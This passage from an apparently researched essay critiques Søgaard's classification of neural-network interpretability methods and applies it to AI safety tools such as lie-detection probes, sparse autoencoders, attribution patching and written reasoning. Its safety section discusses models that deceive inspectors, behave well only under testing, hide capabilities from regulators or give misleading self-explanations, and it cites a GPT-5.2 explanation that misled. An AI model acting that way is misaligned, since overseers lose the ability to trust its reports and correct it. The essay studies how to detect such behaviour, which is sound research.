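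The reason is easiest to see with one input feature. Let *a* be the input plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². The slope of the best-fitting line through the outputs is cov(*a*, *f*(*a*))/σ², where cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. By Stein's lemma, a result about the normal distribution, the average gradient equals this slope. For example, if *f*(*a*) = *a*³, the input is 1 and σ² = 1, both methods give 6, while the plain gradient at 1 is 3.

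With a limited number of noisy copies, the two methods will give slightly different answers. C-LIME also leaves out parts of the original LIME, such as the extra weight for nearby versions and the limit on the number of features in the explanation. But the proof holds for any number of features, and it refutes Observation 3.5 if the observation is read as a claim about equal outputs. Influence functions are another counterexample under the paper's definitions, because inverting *H* directly and solving the minimisation problem exactly give the same score.

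A reader who follows Søgaard's advice to look for equivalent methods within each class would therefore miss some pairs. The framework of Han and colleagues is more useful for finding equivalent methods, because it describes SmoothGrad and C-LIME as using the same neighbourhood with different measures of error. However, it covers fewer methods and leaves out DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM.

### From single inputs to the whole model

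In Observation 3.6, Søgaard says that local methods can always describe a model globally if applied to a representative sample. In the toy model, the gradient for "good" is 2 for the two texts without "not" and −1 for the two with it. The average gradient over all four texts is 0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not". The equal-weight linear fit gave the same numbers.

The sample must be representative because the average depends on how common each kind of text is. If "not" appeared in only one text in ten, the average gradient for "good" would rise to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. That average still would not show that "good" sometimes lowers the score.

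Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME to give a broader view of a model. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), it adds up the absolute LIME scores for each word over a dataset, then selects a few examples that cover the most important words. In an experiment, people had to choose the better of two classifiers. 75% of those who saw randomly selected examples chose correctly, and a higher share did so with SP-LIME's selection. SP-LIME's main drawback is the amount of computation it takes, since it needs a separate LIME explanation for every text in the dataset.

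"Always" in Observation 3.6 is too strong unless the explanations share something that can be added up. LIME scores for the word "good" are easy to combine across texts, but attention weights for the third word of each sentence are not, because that word plays a different role in each sentence.

Averages also give little information about inputs outside the sample. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) includes a proof that, for differentiable functions in general, the gradient at one point is uninformative about the function elsewhere. The proof takes any other differentiable function and changes it only in a tiny region around the point, so that it matches the model there. The same change can be made around each of a thousand points. A large random sample can still give a good estimate of the average gradient, but predicting the model's behaviour on a new input requires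 some assumption about how smooth the model is.

Søgaard's converse claim, that global methods cannot be applied locally, follows almost directly from the book's definition. But a probe needs the sample only for training, and can then classify the subject of a single new sentence as singular or plural. Søgaard recognises this for concept activation, which he describes as learning from a sample how to explain individual examples. The claim does not follow from the paper's definition, because a method can fit new parameters and still need only one input, as LIME does.

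## What the classes say about methods used in AI safety research

Safety researchers mostly want interpretability to find problems that testing misses. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may behave well only during testing. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the internal mechanisms by which a network produces its outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write that a major hope for this work is to detect misaligned processing that a model's behaviour does not reveal.

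Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, call a system deceptive if it gives false or incomplete information when it could give the truth. They also want to find "latent knowledge", which a system has but shows no sign of having. For example, a language model might repeat the misconception that bats are blind even though it has the information that they can see. Observing a system in use cannot establish whether it is deceptive or has latent knowledge, so they look for methods that examine the inside of the network.

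### Four methods and their classes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many vectors at once. Researchers then check which texts activate each vector, hoping it stands for a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers train a lie-detection probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They hope that a mismatch between the probe's output and the model's answer will reveal a lie.

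Attribution patching estimates how much each internal component contributes to the difference between two outputs. A researcher might run "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", record how much each component's activation changes, and multiply that change by the gradient of the score for "are" with respect to the activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a component scores highly only if it responds to the change in the input and the output is sensitive to that response.

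The fourth method is to read the model's written account of its reasoning. The model may write this before its answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or afterwards, when a user asks for an explanation.

The placements below come from applying Søgaard's three questions. He did not make them himself, although he does class probes in general as global and forward.

| Method | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
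| Sparse autoencoder | Global, forward, intermediate | Learns from activations on a large sample of text |
| Lie-detection probe | Global, forward, intermediate | Learns from activations on many labelled statements |
| Attribution patching | Local, backward | Needs one pair of inputs and a backward pass |
| Written reasoning | Local, forward, discrete output | Needs one input and uses only the words the model writes |

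The first placement is debatable. Søgaard's 2022 table lists sparse coding, an older technique that describes data with a few active elements, as global and backward. He says global backward methods use training signals to modify or extend a model's parameters, so the label makes sense if the technique changes the model itself. But a sparse autoencoder usually works on an already trained model and, like a probe, sends gradients only through itself.

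The table also puts sparse autoencoders and lie-detection probes in the same class, even though a probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance and an autoencoder may find a concept nobody thought to look for. Räuker and colleagues consider this difference important, because developers cannot list every way a model might fail. They add that any method that relies on a dataset can describe a model's behaviour only on that kind of data.

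### Backward methods and internal components

Attribution patching tests two observations in the 2022 paper. In Observation 3.1, Søgaard says that local backward methods always produce attributions. He reasons that a backward pass ends at the input, so the scores belong to parts of the input. From this he derives Observation 3.4, that only forward methods are used for local layer-wise analysis (comparing a model's layers on individual inputs).

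But a backward pass computes a gradient at every layer on its way to the input, and a researcher can read any of these gradients. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses them to score and compare layers and attention heads, with two forward passes and one backward pass. It averages the scores over several samples, but each sample also has its own scores. Observation 3.1 still holds if "attribution" can include scores for internal components, but Observation 3.4 does not, because it assumes that only inputs are scored.

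Søgaard could use the book's stricter definition of "backward". Under that definition, attribution patching would be a forward method, because it also uses activations from forward passes, and it would no longer be a counterexample. However, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also use the difference between an input and a reference input, and he lists both as backward.

The exceptions also predate his paper. Räuker and colleagues describe several earlier uses of gradient attribution on internal neurons, including a 2021 search for where a language model stores certain facts. Both observations are empirical, so these exceptions refute them as generalisations but do not affect his definitions.

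### Can a local method be unfaithful?

In Observation 3.2, Søgaard claims that only global methods can be unfaithful. This follows from his narrow definition of faithfulness, since local methods fit no new parameters and so leave no fitting error. He defends the claim in a footnote, arguing that local methods only read off quantities that are not meant to simulate anything, so a local method can be misinterpreted but cannot be unfaithful.

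LIME is hard to reconcile with this claim, because Søgaard calls it local but it leaves a fitting error, as in the "not good" example. Attribution patching raises a different problem. It involves no fitting, but researchers use it to estimate the result of a slower method, activation patching. That method replaces one component's activation with its value from the other input, reruns the rest of the model and measures how the output changes.

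If *a* is the activation, δ the change in it and *M* the output score, the two methods compute:

- activation patching: *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)
- attribution patching: ∇*M*(*a*) · δ

Attribution patching is a straight-line approximation of activation patching. If *M*(*a*) = *a*³, *a* = 1 and δ = 1, the true effect is 8 − 1 = 7, but attribution patching gives 3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods' scores for connections between components and found that one set of scores explained about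 a quarter of the variation in the other (R² = 0.27).

One cause is saturation. *AtP* (2024) gives the example of an attention weight that is already close to its maximum. A small change to the component feeding it has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change might matter a lot. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that attribution patching is unreliable wherever the gradient is near zero. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, and reduce it by adding a second-order term. In the cubic example, this term is 3, which raises the estimate to 6. On one task with Llama-3.1-8B, adding the term cut the error from 20% to 8%.

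Søgaard could reply that the gradient is correct and the mistake is to read it as the effect of an intervention. But the same defence would work for global methods, since a probe is exactly the classifier its training produced, and one could say that people only misinterpret it. The difference is that a probe is trained to minimise an explicit error, while attribution patching has a target but doesn't minimise any explicit error defined by it.

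### Experiments on written explanations

Written explanations are harder to defend in this way, because they contain statements about the model that can be false. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. They asked 18 models to answer yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. For each case, they then chose a similar one from the same dataset, which in most datasets differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the original model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

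The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. But 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors answered wrongly after reading them.

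In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Some of the failures, but not all, come from randomness rather than bad explanations. Qwen3-32B does not always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%.

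Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They found that the original explanations helped more in all five model families, and they take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from a plausible account of why any model might give that answer.

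Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to classify a text, then to make the smallest edit that would change their own classification. They then had each model classify its edited text, and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

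Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing a text brought its edits closer to what human annotators had marked, but made them less likely to change the label. A safety team that judged explanations by how sensible they looked could therefore choose the less faithful ones.

Under Søgaard's definition, none of these failures is unfaithfulness, because writing an explanation doesn't involve fitting new parameters. Mayne and colleagues use the more common meaning. They compare a written explanation to the simple model that LIME fits, since both should predict what the original model does on similar inputs. Both definitions concern errors in reproducing a model's behaviour, but Søgaard counts such errors as unfaithfulness only if the method fitted parameters to reduce them.

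This makes Observation 3.2 true by definition but a poor guide to which methods to trust. It would rule out unfaithfulness in a model's written reasoning but allow it in a probe. The experiments are a better guide, though they have an important limit for safety work. Mayne and colleagues studied models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and say it is still unknown how their results relate to cases where a model tries to hide it.

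### Why large networks are opaque

In 2024 Søgaard asked what makes neural networks opaque and distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot generally say why an input leads to an output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data.

Søgaard considered five possible causes of opacity and tested each by adding it to a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree. If the model became opaque, the added property was enough to cause opacity.

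| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: continuous rather than discrete values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training in small batches, where order matters | No | Yes |

Small decision trees are nonlinear but easy to read, while a tree with millions of branches is hard to read even though each branch is simple. A network with only two parameters may be easy to use by hand, but the values of those parameters can depend on the order of thousands of training examples. Søgaard makes an exception for training algorithms guaranteed to reach the same result in any order.

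The argument about size needs a qualification, because a network could have a billion parameters but depend on only ten of them, and an expert who knew which ten could explain it. Søgaard partly anticipates this by pointing out that many problems have no such compact solution. His conclusion therefore applies best to networks that nobody can shrink without changing what they do.

If size causes inference-opacity, an explanation has to be much smaller than the network, and a smaller explanation leaves more out. Søgaard describes this as a trade-off between faithfulness and brevity. One could choose an explanation by minimising

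difference from the network + λ × size of the explanation,

where λ sets how much brevity matters. Pruning often keeps too much: removing 95% of a million parameters still leaves 50,000. Saliency maps, which give each part of an input a score, go to the other extreme. Søgaard describes them as approximating a network with a very small linear model, and cites research suggesting that these approximations are unreliable.

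This criticism is hard to reconcile with Observation 3.2. Researchers often make saliency maps from gradients, and according to the 2022 paper, gradients do not simulate anything and so cannot be unfaithful. Søgaard may have meant only maps from methods that fit a model, such as LIME, but he does not limit the criticism to them. In practice, he had come to use "faithful" in something close to its usual sense.

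### What a lie-detection probe detects

In Observation 3.3, Søgaard says that global methods can at best be faithful up to their expected fitting error, and only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The second condition is a serious one for lie detection, because a probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly on simple facts is not guaranteed to be as accurate when a model tries to mislead an inspector. Williams and colleagues report that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found problems with how existing probes generalised, which led other researchers to build new datasets.

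Even on familiar data, a small fitting error does not show that a probe gives a true picture of how the model works. A probe could be fully faithful in Søgaard's sense and still mislead, because the model may not use the information the probe found. Räuker and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for the probe to learn.

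Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, known as feature splitting. Depending on the settings a researcher chooses, the same activations may yield a few broad concepts or many narrow ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true components. Williams, Søgaard and seven co-authors argue that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model, so the best division for detecting deception may not be the best for another purpose.

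Lie detection also requires a definition of lying. On the standard philosophical view, lying means asserting something one does not believe, and deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief. Honest mistakes, jokes and role play can involve false statements without being lies. A probe that detects only whether a statement is true therefore cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake.

A deception detector would need to find something in the model that works like a belief, then compare it with what the model writes. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a suitable way. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along a probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. Detecting intentional deception would also require evidence of intent. Researchers could instead call any predictably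 misleading output deceptive, but that definition leaves out the internal states that interpretability is supposed to reveal.

Even a working detector would not settle what to do about each case. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that conceal information:

- one that hides dangerous capabilities from regulators
- one that withholds public figures' home addresses
- one that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and directs them to emergency care

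A detector might flag all three, but only the first is clearly something to remove.

### Sorting methods by the part of the network

Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works and sorted methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, individual neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. They then divided each group into intrinsic methods, which are applied during training, and post-hoc methods, which are applied afterward. They chose this order because they think how a technique operates on a network matters more to engineers than when it is applied.

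This gives someone looking for a tool information that Søgaard's classes don't. His local-backward class contains both input gradients and attribution patching, but only attribution patching identifies components an engineer could modify. Räuker and colleagues cover gradient attribution for neurons but not for inputs, which are outside their survey's scope. But they acknowledge that their scheme separates related methods, such as training techniques that make weights specialise in particular tasks and similar techniques for neurons.

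The survey's treatment of written explanations also supports Søgaard's complaint about the intrinsic/post-hoc division. It classes self-explaining models as intrinsic methods, which it defines as working during training. But it also includes there explanations that users get by prompting a language model that is already trained, and these fit its definition of post-hoc.

Williams and colleagues list Søgaard's 2021 book among many existing taxonomies but do not use its classes. They say a central division is between models that are interpretable by design and attempts to interpret "black box" models, which is close to the intrinsic/post-hoc division Søgaard had rejected. But they use it to place mechanistic interpretability among other research programmes rather than to classify every method, so a few borderline cases do little harm.
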